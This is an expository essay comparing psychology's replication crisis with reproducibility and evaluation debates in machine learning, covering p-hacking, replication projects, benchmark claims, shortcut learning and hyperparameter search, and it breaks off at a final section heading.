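# Replication and Reform in Machine Learning and Psychology, and How Benchmarks Decide Which Claims Are Checked

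## What happened in psychology, and how does machine learning test its claims?

The replication crisis is the period, beginning around 2011, in which psychologists discovered that many findings in their leading journals did not recur when other researchers reran the studies. Psychologists changed many of their working habits in response. Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn a task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Its researchers have argued about the reliability of their papers since about 2017, and critics often cite psychology as the precedent. But the two fields rely on different kinds of evidence. Psychologists typically run an experiment and apply a statistical test to the result, while machine-learning researchers typically run a program on a benchmark, which is a fixed task, dataset and scoring rule, and compare its score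 with those of earlier programs.

### A coin-guessing example

Suppose someone claims to be able to predict coin flips and gets 15 out of 20 right. Someone guessing at random would get 10 right on average, and would get 15 or more right about 2.1% of the time. This probability, 0.021, is the result's p-value. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and the test's assumptions held. By convention, psychologists call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is below 0.05, so 15 correct predictions would count as evidence for the claim, but 14 (p = 0.058) would not. The p-value is not the probability that the claim is false, because it is calculated by assuming that the claim is false.

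If the gift is real but modest, and the guesser is right 60% of the time, a run of 20 guesses has only about a 13% chance of reaching 15 hits. This is the study's statistical power, meaning its probability of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect exists. With 200 guesses, the power would be about 86%.

Publication bias arises when journals prefer positive results. If a hundred laboratories each test an ordinary guesser 20 times, about two of them will see 15 or more hits by luck. If only those two publish, readers see two successes and no failures. Publication bias also exaggerates real effects. Laboratories that study the 60% guesser can publish only when they see 75% or better, so published results will overstate the guesser's accuracy, and the next team will plan too small a study because it trusts the published figure.

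### 2011: precognition and a Beatles song

The paper that set off the crisis resembled this example. Daryl Bem's *Feeling the Future* (2011) reported nine experiments, with more than 1,000 participants, on whether future events can influence people's present responses. In the first, 100 Cornell undergraduates each completed 36 trials in which they saw two curtains on a screen and tried to click on the one that hid a picture. The computer chose the picture and its position only after the click. When the picture was erotic, the students found it 53.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.01). For all other pictures, the rate was 49.8%. Eight of the nine experiments gave significant results, and the combined p-value was about one in 75 billion. Bem set a minimum of 100 participants to give an 80% chance of detecting effects of the size usual in this literature.

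Few psychologists believed the conclusion that people can sense the future. But if it was false, a respected researcher using his field's accepted methods had produced many significant results for a false claim. *Psychology's Renaissance* (Nelson, Simmons and Simonsohn, 2018), an insiders' history of the period, describes colleagues starting to wonder how that could happen. FORRT's *Feeling the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists eight later attempts to repeat the experiments, of which seven failed and one had mixed results. Bem responded with an analysis of 90 studies that he read as support. A stricter joint study by believers and sceptics then found no effect, according to a later addition to Replication Index's *Why the Journal of Personality and Social Psychology Should Retract Article* (2018).

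Within months, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) explained how such evidence could arise. In *False-Positive Psychology*, they set out to prove the impossible claim that listening to a song can make people younger. They had undergraduates listen to a song and then give their date of birth. They reported that, among 20 students who heard either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental piece, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The data were real and the test was legitimate.

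The result depended on choices they had first left out and then disclosed. They had recruited 34 students and played some of them a third song. They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants without deciding in advance when to stop. They had asked roughly a dozen questions, on topics from political orientation to the square root of 100, and had chosen to adjust for the age of each student's father. Without that adjustment, the difference shrank and the p-value rose to 0.33. The reporting standards of the time allowed all of these omissions.

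Simmons and colleagues used the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for such choices about design and analysis, which researchers can make, knowingly or not, in ways that favour the result they want. To measure how much these choices increase false positives, they simulated 15,000 experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often at least one of the available analyses gave p < 0.05. A single test chosen in advance would do so 5% of the time.

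| Freedom the simulated researcher uses | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Two outcome measures, reported singly or averaged | 9.5% |
| Ten more participants per group if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Adjusting for gender, or not | 11.7% |
| Three conditions, with freedom to drop one | 12.6% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

Each liberty looks harmless alone, but a researcher who takes all four will "find" a nonexistent effect more often than not. The proposed remedy was for researchers to disclose their stopping rule, list every measure and condition, and show the result with and without any exclusions or adjustments.

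The practice later became known as p-hacking, and Nelson and colleagues use it to explain why nearly every published psychology study was significant even though psychologists had known since the 1960s that most of their studies had too little power. The traditional explanation, called the file drawer, was that failed studies went unpublished. Nelson and colleagues find this implausible, since few people abandon a study after one disappointing test instead of trying another analysis. They argue that small studies kept producing significant results this way, so nobody learned from experience to run bigger ones. Their argument rests partly on plausibility, and they coined the term themselves, but a survey by Leslie John and colleagues gives it some support. About 65% of the psychologists who answered admitted having left an outcome measure out of a report.

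In the same two years, Diederik Stapel, a prominent social psychologist, confessed to fabricating data for decades. A research team also failed to replicate a famous experiment in which students reminded of old age walked more slowly. By then many psychologists wanted to know how much of the literature would replicate, which they could not learn from a simulation or a single failed replication.

### One hundred replications

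Brian Nosek, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, began organising joint replication efforts in 2011. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reports the best known of them, in which 270 authors repeated 100 studies from the 2008 volumes of three leading journals. The organisers released articles for replication in batches, beginning with each journal's first issue of the year, which made it harder to pick out suspicious results. Each team normally repeated the last experiment in an article and chose one key result to test. Before collecting new data, it asked the original authors for materials and comments and posted its plan publicly (preregistration). The samples gave an average power of 92% to detect effects of the size first reported. The selection was still skewed, because teams tended not to claim studies that needed macaques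 or brain scanners.

Ninety-seven of the 100 original studies had reported a positive result. If all those effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the replications should have reached significance, but only 35 (36%) did. Counting significant results is crude because a replication with p = 0.06 counts as a failure, so the change in effect size is more informative. The average effect, expressed as a correlation where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. Significant effects replicated more often in cognitive psychology (21 of 42) than in social psychology (14 of 55). Original results with very low p-values also replicated more often than those just under the threshold, as one would expect if many of the borderline results had been luck. The experience of the original team made almost no difference.

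Gilbert, King and colleagues (2016), in *Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*, replied that the data did not support claims of a crisis. They objected that many of the replications had not really repeated the original study. One original study asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but its replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Such departures add random error, and Gilbert and colleagues estimated how much from Many Labs, a project in which 36 laboratories repeated the same set of studies. They treated each laboratory's result in turn as the "original" and found that only 65.5% of the other laboratories' results fell inside its 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. By that measure, more than 34 of the Collaboration's 100 replications should have failed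 even if every original effect was true. They also suspected bias, because original authors had endorsed 69% of the replication plans beforehand, and 59.7% of the endorsed replications succeeded, compared with 15.4% of the rest.

Anderson, Bahník and colleagues (2016) replied for the Collaboration in *Response to Comment on "Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science"*. They calculated that sampling error alone would have left 78.5% of the replications in agreement with the originals on the confidence-interval measure, but only 47.4% agreed. They also found a flaw in the comparison with Many Labs. In about half of the "failures" there, the second result was larger than the first, but only 5% of the Collaboration's replications were failures of this kind. Careless copying that only adds random error would not easily explain this pattern, because it should push results up about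 as often as down, and 83% of the replications came out smaller than the original.

The endorsement figures were harder to interpret. Anderson and colleagues pointed out that authors who privately doubted a finding might be the ones who withheld approval, and that in 18 of the "unendorsed" cases the authors had simply not replied. But they accepted that differences between laboratories matter and that their power calculations had relied on original effect sizes that were probably inflated. They concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic readings and that neither was yet warranted. In *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, Gilbert, King and colleagues welcomed this as agreement that the study gave no grounds for pessimism.

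A direct test came four years later. In *Many Labs 5*, Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) took ten of the eleven replications whose plans the original authors had criticised in advance. They revised the plans, put them through peer review, and ran the old and new versions side by side in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per finding. If poor copying had caused the failures, the revised versions should have done better. The median effect was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, against 0.37 in the original papers. The pooled estimates ranged from 0 to 0.15, so some of these effects may be real but tiny, but the critics' explanation fails for the cases where it should have worked best. A later project covering the social sciences more widely replicated about half of 164 findings, as The New York Times (2026) reported, so the 2015 result was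 not a fluke.

### Inside a machine-learning paper

*The worst of both worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022), which compares how the two fields go wrong, describes the typical psychological claim as a statement of cause and effect, often one that predicts the direction of a difference but not its size. The typical machine-learning claim is that a new method predicts more accurately than the state of the art, which is the best score published so far on a benchmark.

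A paper might propose a new kind of layer for a neural network, a program built from many adjustable numbers, that names the object in a photograph. The benchmark for this task contains 60,000 labelled photographs. Its makers have split them into a training set of 50,000, from which the network learns, and a test set of 10,000, which researchers use only to measure performance. The split matters because a network that had memorised its training photographs would score perfectly on them but might be useless on any others.

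Before training, the researchers choose the hyperparameters. These are settings that the network does not learn from data, such as the learning rate, which controls how far it corrects itself after each mistake. They also choose a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in the run, such as the network's starting values and the order in which it sees the photographs. Then they train the network, score it on the test set and print the result next to the baselines, the existing methods against which they compare their own. With invented figures, the central table might look like this:

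| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Baseline A | 93.9% |
| Baseline B (previous best) | 94.8% |
| New method | **95.3%** |
| New method, without the new layer | 94.9% |
| New method, without extra cropping of the training photographs | 94.7% |

The bold figure is the paper's main claim, that the method correctly names 50 more photographs out of 10,000 than the previous best. The last two rows are ablations, runs in which the researchers remove one component to see what it contributed. Without the new layer, the method still slightly outperforms the previous best, but without cropping, an old technique, it does worse. A reader who saw only the first three rows would credit the layer with the whole gain.

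The table presents a comparison that anyone with the same photographs and enough computing power can, in principle, repeat. It contains no p-value, and there is no stated hypothesis beyond the expectation that the new method will score higher.

### Reproduction, replication and generalisation

"Run again" can mean several things, and the two fields have not settled on terms for them. Reproduction means obtaining a paper's reported result again from the original data and code. For the imaginary paper, that means downloading the program, running it and getting 95.3%. Replication means testing the claim again with new data or an independent implementation. Another team might write the method afresh from the published description, or collect 10,000 new photographs of the same kind. Generalisation means that the result also holds under different conditions, such as with blurred pictures from a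 security camera.

A result can pass the first check, reproduction, and fail the second. Anyone who reanalysed the data from the 20 students reported in the Beatles study would get p = 0.040 every time, even though the study's conclusion is absurd. In machine learning, even reproduction can fail, because outsiders often lack the tuning settings, random seeds or computing equipment, as Hullman and colleagues note.

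These differences are hard to see because researchers use the same terms to mean different things. Hullman and colleagues use "reproducibility" only for work with the same software and data, and "replication" for implementing a described method again. By that definition, the Open Science Collaboration's studies were not about reproducibility, although the word is in its paper's title, because every one of them gathered new data. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) instead divide reproducibility into two kinds. "Methodological" reproducibility verifies a result using methods as close as possible to the original, and "inferential" reproducibility verifies the conclusion using independent methods. They judge that machine learning does well on the methodological kind, with its public code and shared datasets, but needs more of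 the inferential kind. The claim that "machine learning has a reproducibility problem" can therefore mean that the code will not run or that the conclusion is wrong.

### The alchemy dispute

Machine learning's own dispute began with a different complaint, about the growing gap between what the field's techniques could do and what anyone understood about them. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said in an award speech at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences (since renamed NeurIPS), that "machine learning has become alchemy", as Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reported. In his view, his colleagues worked by trial and error, as medieval alchemists had. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which he wrote a few days later with Ben Recht of Berkeley, co-author of the talk, explained that they had meant the word to describe a method that gets practical results, not as an insult.

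Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, took it as an insult anyway, writing in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, "It's insulting, yes. But never mind that: It's wrong!" He argued that understanding is good but so is inventing new techniques, and that in the history of technology the working device has almost always come before the theory.

LeCun and Rahimi disagree less than their tone suggests. LeCun was defending the right to build things before anyone can explain them, and much of what Rahimi later asked for needs no theory. In a report for the journal *Science* in May 2018, excerpts of which appear on MindBlog (2018), Rahimi recommended ablation studies and "sliced analysis", which means breaking a score down to see whether an improvement in one area has made another worse. François Chollet, also at Google, complained in the same report that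 researchers adopt pet methods for setting the learning rate without knowing why one works better than another, and spoke of "folklore and magic spells". Hutson, who wrote the report, separates this lack of understanding from the field's reproducibility problem in *Has Artificial Intelligence Become Alchemy?*. That seems right, since a method that nobody understands may still give the same result every time.

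In early 2019 the BBC ran the headline "Machine Learning 'Causing Science Crisis'", and other outlets followed. They were reporting on a talk by Genevera Allen of Rice University about scientists in other fields who use machine learning as a tool, so the headlines had little to do with whether machine-learning researchers could trust one another's results. Allen's examples came from medical research in which an algorithm had sorted patients into subtypes of a disease, and the subtypes did not hold up. Argamon (2019), in *People Cause Replication Problems, Not Machine Learning*, objected that the researchers could have caught the error by checking whether their groupings survived small changes to the data, and that nobody blames statistics itself when someone misuses a statistical test.

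Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt had taken up that question the year before in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018), a critique of how their colleagues write papers. In comparing machine learning with psychology, Bell and Kampman repeat two of its warnings, that researchers pass off intuition and experience as theory, and that a reported gain often comes from changes to the hyperparameters rather than from the idea the researchers credit. In the imaginary table above, the new method beats the previous best by half a percentage point. If its inventors tried 200 combinations of settings for their own network but copied the baseline's settings from an old paper, that half point may come from the extra tuning, and the ablation rows would not reveal it.

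## Which errors do the two fields share?

Tuning one's own network 200 times but never tuning the baseline is a researcher degree of freedom, like those behind the Beatles study. Hullman and colleagues drew on hundreds of papers to compare experimental social psychology with supervised learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. They found matching faults at every stage of a study, from collecting the data to reporting the result. Because their comparison is a catalogue of criticisms, it can show that a fault occurs in both fields but not how common it is in either.

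| Stage | Social psychology | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whichever students are at hand | Whatever text and pictures are on the web |
| Choice of model | A simple equation for behaviour with many tangled causes | A flexible model that can score well by using one easy clue |
| Selection and evaluation | Trying analyses until one is significant | Trying settings and measures until one beats the state of the art |
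| Reporting | Claims about "people" from one experiment | Claims about "reading" from one benchmark |

### Convenient data

Researchers in both fields often choose samples for convenience. Social psychologists have often recruited people nearby, mostly university students in rich Western countries. Machine-learning researchers often reuse existing datasets because large labelled ones are too expensive to create. These datasets typically consist of material from the web that paid crowd workers have labelled. A network trained on few examples of a group of people will tend to make more errors on that group. Hullman and colleagues note that this can happen even with a random sample, if the group is a small minority of the population.

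Larger samples do not remove sampling bias. Many psychologists now recruit online, but it is unclear whether online participants are more varied than students, and online studies rely more on self-reports, which adds noise. A larger sample can even make things worse, because it shrinks the margin of error but leaves the bias unchanged. For example, a survey of a million volunteers may produce a very precise estimate that holds only for people who volunteer for surveys.

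Researchers in both fields can also adjust their data after seeing early results. A psychologist can check which exclusions help before deciding which participants to exclude as outliers, or can rewrite the instructions in one pilot study after another until the effect appears. In machine translation, some researchers have removed artefacts of translation from their data, which made the task simpler and raised the scores. Any of these decisions may be justified, but a reader who sees only the final dataset cannot tell whether the researchers would have made the same decision if it had weakened their results.

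The two fields worry about different kinds of measurement error. In psychology the main concern is random noise. If the noise is large compared with any plausible effect, even a carefully run study is hopeless. Critics of machine learning worry more about errors that consistently go one way for some groups of people. Others use the resulting programs to make decisions, so the harm can go beyond a wrong paper. For example, if a university that admitted too few women relies on a program trained on its past admissions, it will go on rejecting women.

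### The crud factor and shortcut learning

In psychology, nearly everything correlates at least slightly with everything else, which the psychologist Paul Meehl called the "crud factor". Suppose a theory predicts that tidy people are more generous. Tidiness and generosity probably both vary with age, income and upbringing, so they will almost certainly correlate a little for reasons unrelated to the theory. With enough participants, the correlation will be statistically significant. Since the theory predicts only the direction of the correlation, its prediction has about an even chance of being correct even if the theory is worthless.

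Crud is a real correlation with the wrong explanation attached, so it replicates, and a bigger study makes it more statistically significant. False positives like those in the Beatles study arise by chance instead, and they tend to vanish when someone repeats the study.

The counterpart in machine learning is shortcut learning, in which a model picks up a simple rule that works on the benchmark but fails in harder conditions. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academic researchers, retells a story about an American military project to train a model to recognise tanks in photographs. The pictures with and without tanks were taken in different weather, and the model learned to look at the colour of the sky. The story may be apocryphal, but Hullman and colleagues cite evidence that the standard training procedure favours the simplest clues available, so a network may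 rely on colour and texture and ignore an object's shape.

Machine learning's usual check, a test set, fails to detect shortcuts just as replication fails to detect crud. If the test photographs were taken on the same days as the training photographs, the sky will predict the answer in both sets, and a model that relies on it will score well. A test set exposes memorisation, but not a clue that works for the wrong reason and works equally well on the test data.

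The parallel has a limit, because a correlation that ruins a causal claim may still be good for prediction. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of tides and the brightness of the night, which both depend on the phase of the moon. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, but someone who knew only the tides could still make useful guesses about the light. The tank detector, too, would work as long as tanks appeared only in one kind of weather. Whether a clue counts as a shortcut therefore depends on where people intend to use the model, and the benchmark score does not contain that information. Hullman and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a mismatch between the clues people expect a model to use and the clues it does use, rather than as a failure to learn.

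Both fields share a problem called underspecification. In machine learning, many different models can reach the same score on a test set and then behave quite differently in use, so the score alone gives no reason to prefer one of them. In psychology, several explanations may fit the same data equally well, although a paper may present only one.

Researchers in both fields also tend to assume that the world is more orderly than it is. Psychologists and political scientists have reported that voting depends on seemingly trivial influences, such as a recent shark attack or whether the voter is menstruating. If many such influences were large, they would interfere with one another, and researchers would struggle to observe a steady effect of any single one, so the published effects are harder to believe together than separately. In machine learning, researchers usually shuffle the data and split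 it at random, which assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. A model of shoppers' habits may predict well on a random split and fail a year later because the habits have changed.

### Searching for a good result

Bell and Kampman compare psychologists' search for significance to machine-learning researchers' search for a score above the state of the art. In psychology, HARKing ("hypothesising after the results are known") means presenting an idea that the data suggested as if it had been a prediction. Bell and Kampman see the same thing when machine-learning researchers test various ideas on a benchmark and publish only the most promising. They also liken searching through hyperparameters until a desired result appears to p-hacking.

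Hyperparameter search is an ordinary part of building a model. It does no harm if researchers search for good settings on one portion of the data, usually called a validation set, and then score the winner once on a test set they have not touched. A psychologist who p-hacks by trying ten analyses on the same participants normally has no untouched data left, and does not adjust the winning p-value for the other nine analyses. Hyperparameter search becomes like p-hacking when researchers choose settings by their test scores, which is a form of leakage, or when they tune their own method much more than its rivals.

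Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?* (2025) that a search spoils the evidence only if it would easily have turned up a favourable result even if the claim were false. For example, a DNA match found by searching a whole database is still good evidence because the matching procedure is reliable.

When Mayo presented these ideas at a conference, the philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that public leaderboards invite something like p-hacking, because contestants can keep adjusting their programs to the published rankings. Mayo answered that competitions keep test data hidden and limit submissions, and she wrote afterwards that she was "not yet convinced" that the two are alike. Ben Recht, who co-wrote the alchemy talk and was in the audience, has written that he does not see contestants gaming leaderboards, although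 his own formal analysis implies that they should be able to.

Mayo finds a closer match in "fairness hacking". A company that audits its own program for discrimination can try several definitions of fairness and ways of dividing people into groups, then report a combination that shows no significant difference. This is literally p-hacking, since the auditor is running significance tests. The only difference from the usual case is that the auditor may be hoping for a result that is not significant.

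Machine-learning researchers may find the search harder to notice in their own work than psychologists do. In *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*, an earlier blog post on the same comparison, Jessica Hullman (2021) observes that psychologists mostly adjust things they understand, such as which participants to include. Machine-learning researchers often change a setting whose effects nobody fully understands and rerun the program, so they may not realise that they are cherry-picking. Hullman also suggests that an experimenter in psychology who would like the control group to do badly is a counterpart to the neglected baseline.

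Bell and Kampman propose borrowing multiverse analysis from psychology. Researchers run their analysis with every reasonable combination of choices and report all the results. In the Beatles study, this would have shown readers that the effect depended on adjusting for the age of the students' fathers. In machine learning, researchers would report scores for all reasonable hyperparameter settings.

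The idea is sound, but it takes far more computation in machine learning than in psychology. Three settings with five reasonable values each give 125 combinations. A psychologist can run 125 analyses of a small dataset in seconds, whereas a machine-learning researcher would have to train the network 125 times. That is infeasible for the largest models, so a researcher would have to sample a few combinations instead.

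### Claims broader than the evidence

Psychologists often present the results of an experiment on students at one university as a statement about how "people" behave. Hullman and colleagues call such statements "stylised facts", simplified claims that authors present as generally true. In the comments under her post *Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025), Hullman finds the same habit in machine learning. A paper may show that a method beat its rivals in a few comparisons, but conclude by implying that the method is superior and should replace earlier ones.

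The names of benchmarks encourage readers to treat a score as a measure of the ability named. A model may do well on a "reading comprehension" test without using the passage it is supposed to comprehend. Psychologists also use grand labels, but they study people, to whom words like "comprehension" apply in their ordinary sense.

Papers in both fields also leave out failed attempts. In psychology these are analyses that did not reach significance, and in machine learning they are models that scored worse than the one reported. Hullman and colleagues point out that the reported score is then the best case, not the performance others should expect. Calculating the uncertainty would mean training the model repeatedly, for instance with different seeds, and authors may skip this to save money.

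### Could anyone refute these claims?

Hullman and colleagues also argue that both fields accept claims that nobody could refute, "both by design and convention". A typical hypothesis in social psychology predicts only a direction, so almost any positive result confirms it. To refute it, a critic would have to show that there is no effect, which is much harder than showing that there is one. The effects that Ebersole and colleagues retested shrank to a fraction of their original size, but even effects that small can be consistent with a hypothesis that predicts only their direction.

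Defenders of a finding can also blame a failed replication on the participants or the setting, because authors seldom specify which people and situations their claim covers. Gilbert and colleagues did this with the honeymoon study. Bell and Kampman attribute part of this problem to psychology's theories, many of which can explain a finding afterwards but make no definite prediction, so conflicting theories survive.

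A typical machine-learning paper delivers a program and a score. If the claim is that the program correctly names 95.3% of 10,000 particular photographs, no new photograph can contradict it. A claim about photographs in general could be wrong, but testing it properly would require a second sample from the same population, and benchmark makers rarely describe that population well enough for anyone to draw one. According to Hullman and colleagues, the field therefore confuses engineering artefacts with scientific knowledge, treating a new tool as a general finding.

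This argument is partly right, but it treats several different claims as one. A failed reproduction would be enough to refute a reported score. Other papers claim only that something is possible. One computer program that beats the best human players at Go shows that it is possible, and there is no wider population to sample. Hullman drew a similar distinction in the comments under her 2021 post. The claim that some model beats an older statistical method on one dataset is narrower than the claim that this type of model beats it on this type of task, and the argument applies only to the broader claim.

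Even the broader claim is easier to refute than Hullman and colleagues suggest. They report that on the rare occasions when researchers have collected a fresh sample to test a benchmark result, the original claims no longer held, which means that those claims were testable. Defenders could still object that the new examples were harder, and psychologists can make the same kind of objection. The remedy in both fields is for authors to say in advance which cases their claim covers.

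Researchers have already put claims about which of two methods is better to demanding tests. Moritz Hardt explains in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, but that the ranking of the models largely does. ImageNet is the collection of labelled photographs on which image recognition advanced during the 2010s. To test its rankings, researchers built ImageNot, a dataset of the same size but otherwise as different from ImageNet as they could make it. They trained the main models of the period on it from scratch, and the models came out in the same order. A different order would have counted against the claim that one of these models was better than another.

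Hardt warns that this stability does not extend to the benchmarks now common for language models, which combine many tasks into a single ranking. Adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order of the top models.

So benchmark claims go unrefuted mainly by convention. Nothing in the design of a benchmark prevents researchers from stating what would count against them. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) shows one way to do this. It treats the statement "this algorithm predicts what it is meant to predict", rather than something related, as a scientific hypothesis, and proposes a test that an algorithm would probably fail if the statement were false. This follows Mayo's standard, under which a claim is supported only if it passes a test that would probably have exposed a flaw. A high score on the tank photographs would not support the claim that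 the model recognises tanks, because a model that recognised only the weather would have achieved the same score.

### Where the comparison weakens

Psychologists mostly want to explain behaviour, while machine-learning researchers mostly want to predict. A psychologist fits a simple equation and interprets its coefficients as facts about people, so leaving out an important cause can make the interpretation wrong. A machine-learning model need not resemble the process that produced the data if its predictions are good. This difference has been shrinking because even researchers who care only about prediction now ask what their models rely on, as a result of shortcut learning.

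The fields also differ in the size of their effects and in how easily they can enlarge their samples. Social psychologists often look for small effects in noisy measurements, and recruiting each extra participant takes time and money. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) point out in *Reproducibility* that most AI research needs no volunteers, so its experiments can be much larger. Years of improvement on a benchmark can add up to a gain far too big to be luck, but a single paper may report a gain of half a percentage point, which may well be luck. Psychology's problems are therefore a better guide to individual machine-learning papers than to the field's overall progress.

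Rerunning code is easier than repeating an experiment on people. In *Frictionless reproducibility* (2023), Andrew Gelman, a statistician and one of Hullman's co-authors, contrasts the unreplicable research that has damaged social psychology with analyses that anyone can repeat at the press of a button. Recht goes much further in *Metascience of pull requests* (2025), describing machine-learning papers as advertisements for pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. He argues that readers do not need pages of statistical checks because they can try the code and decide for themselves. He also thinks that critics have "wildly overstated" the damage that p-hacking does to science.

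Recht's argument is strong where the product is a tool. If a method does not work, people who try it will find out, and Hullman agrees that cherry-picked results are more likely to be exposed in machine learning than in social science. The argument is weaker where a paper also explains why the tool works. Someone who downloads the imaginary photograph classifier and gets good results will not learn whether the new layer or the old cropping technique produced them. Outsiders also cannot test a method if they cannot obtain the code or afford to run it. Recht is well aware of this, and the one requirement he would impose is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. He also complains that research on closed commercial models can teach the field very little.

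Research on finished language models may bring the two fields closer together again, because giving such a model instructions and recording its answers is much like running a psychology experiment. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) applies psychology's "garden of forking paths" to this work. The phrase, from Gelman and Eric Loken, refers to the many analyses a researcher might have chosen had the data looked different. Hullman adds that rewording a question in a way no person would think important can produce a very different answer, a problem psychologists seldom face on this scale. A researcher can easily try a hundred wordings in an afternoon, whether to check that a result is robust or to find one wording that gives the desired result.

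Hullman and colleagues see another advantage for machine learning in what they call a "cat and mouse" dynamic. When researchers discovered that changes too small for people to see could make a model misclassify a picture, others treated the weakness as a technical problem and invented methods that made models harder to fool. Social psychology has no obvious equivalent, since learning that a famous effect does not replicate doesn't show anyone how to find a better one. But the dynamic depends on researchers being able to measure a weakness and compete to reduce it. They have done this with fragile models, but it is hard to see how they could do it with authors' failure to report unsuccessful runs.

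### The worst of both worlds

Many reformers want the two fields to exchange methods because each has strengths the other lacks. Psychologists could test their theories by prediction, and machine-learning researchers could use more statistics and more controlled experiments. Hullman and colleagues favour such exchanges, but warn that researchers may borrow a method without learning its limitations and assume that their work is rigorous because "now we do statistical testing" or "now we use a test/train split".

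Careful researchers are often the first to adopt a good method, so for a while the method goes together with good work, and readers can begin to treat it as a sign of quality. Careless researchers then have a reason to adopt it too. This can happen even to preregistration and open data, the reforms psychologists are proudest of. These reforms make a study more honest, but they cannot make up for measurements that are mostly noise.

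Social scientists who borrow machine learning have already had this problem. Hullman's 2021 post describes four political science papers which claimed that machine learning predicted civil wars better than an older statistical method. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later worked with her on the comparison, found leakage in all four, and after they corrected it the claim held in only one. Political scientists had already criticised one of these papers, and its authors had revised their code, but nobody had noticed the leakage because the reviewers knew their own field's mistakes but not those that came with machine learning.

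Something similar happened in research on the replication crisis itself. Youyou and colleagues trained a model on the text of 388 psychology studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, and used it to estimate the replicability of more than 14,000 papers. *Replicating replicability modeling of psychology papers* reports that some papers appeared more than once in the training data, and that the model's predictions were correlated with writing style, which does not make a study replicable. This looks very much like a shortcut. Style may well be a useful clue if careful researchers write differently from careless ones, but authors could then improve their papers' predicted replicability by editing their prose.

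Machine learning has also borrowed from psychology. NeurIPS requires authors to complete a long checklist that includes questions about error bars and statistical significance. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) mocks the checklist as a way for researchers to congratulate themselves on being responsible while the conference still does not require them to release their code. Gelman, who has long criticised the misuse of significance tests, calls the checklist "a nightmare of bureaucratic red tape" in *Steering a middle ground between two extreme takes* (2025). But he rejects Recht's description of statistics as a set of arbitrary rules and thinks one committee's bad advice is no argument against statistics.

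Hullman also worries that statistics can lend work "a guise of rigor", and she does not think significance testing is the answer. But she objects that critics like Recht leave exaggerated claims unchecked. Some papers print error bars without explaining what they represent, and she asks what else would restrain the hype if better reporting of uncertainty is not part of the answer. Recht's reply is openness, which would help with faults that rerunning a program can expose but would not stop authors from claiming more than their program has shown.

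Bell and Kampman were more enthusiastic about borrowing. They called hypothesis testing essential to science and wanted machine-learning researchers to use it more widely, though they warned about the mistakes psychologists had made with it. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams call for preregistration, larger samples and published negative results, so that policymakers can rely on AI research. Their case rests largely on analogy with earlier crises in psychology, economics and cancer biology. They also show that yearly publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 20% in psychology. This growth may well strain peer review, but it is not evidence that the results are wrong.

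What each field borrows from the other should depend on the error being corrected. When researchers have hidden how many things they tried, disclosing all of them would help in either field. But the correlations behind crud and shortcuts are real, so a significance test will confirm them and a preregistered study will find them again. To catch the tank detector's mistake, someone would have to test it on photographs of tanks in different weather.

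## Why do machine-learning papers show tables instead of testing hypotheses?

Few machine-learning papers that announce a better method formally test whether it is better. Király, Mateen and Sonabend (2018), in *NIPS - Not Even Wrong?*, screened the abstracts of 679 papers from the 2017 NIPS conference and assessed 121 that proposed a new supervised-learning method for tabular data. They deliberately checked only whether each step of the argument was present, not whether it was done correctly. Of the 121 papers, 99% tried their method on real data, but only 55% compared it with the state of the art. Confidence intervals appeared in 32%, and none of those papers explained how the intervals were calculated. Only 3%, about four papers, formally compared the new method with a baseline, for example by a significance test.

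A cruder count from the same year found a similar pattern. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, searched the 194 papers from ICLR 2017, a neural-network conference, for terms such as "p-value" and "t-test". Although 174 of the papers had a section on experiments, only eleven contained such a term, and eleven contained "confidence interval". A text search misses papers that describe their error bars in other words, but Bajgar and colleagues also examined more than ten papers that used the same reading-comprehension benchmark and found no test or interval in any of them. Most did not report how many times the experiment was run.

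Translation researchers had a habit of testing for statistical significance and lost it, so a lack of statistical training doesn't easily explain the missing tests. Marie, Fujita and Rubino (2021), in *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research*, read 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation programs. The share that tested whether a difference in scores was statistically significant peaked at 65% in 2011 and fell sharply from 2016. Most authors instead relied on the size of the difference, usually in BLEU, a score for how closely a program's wording matches a human translation.

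### After the checklists

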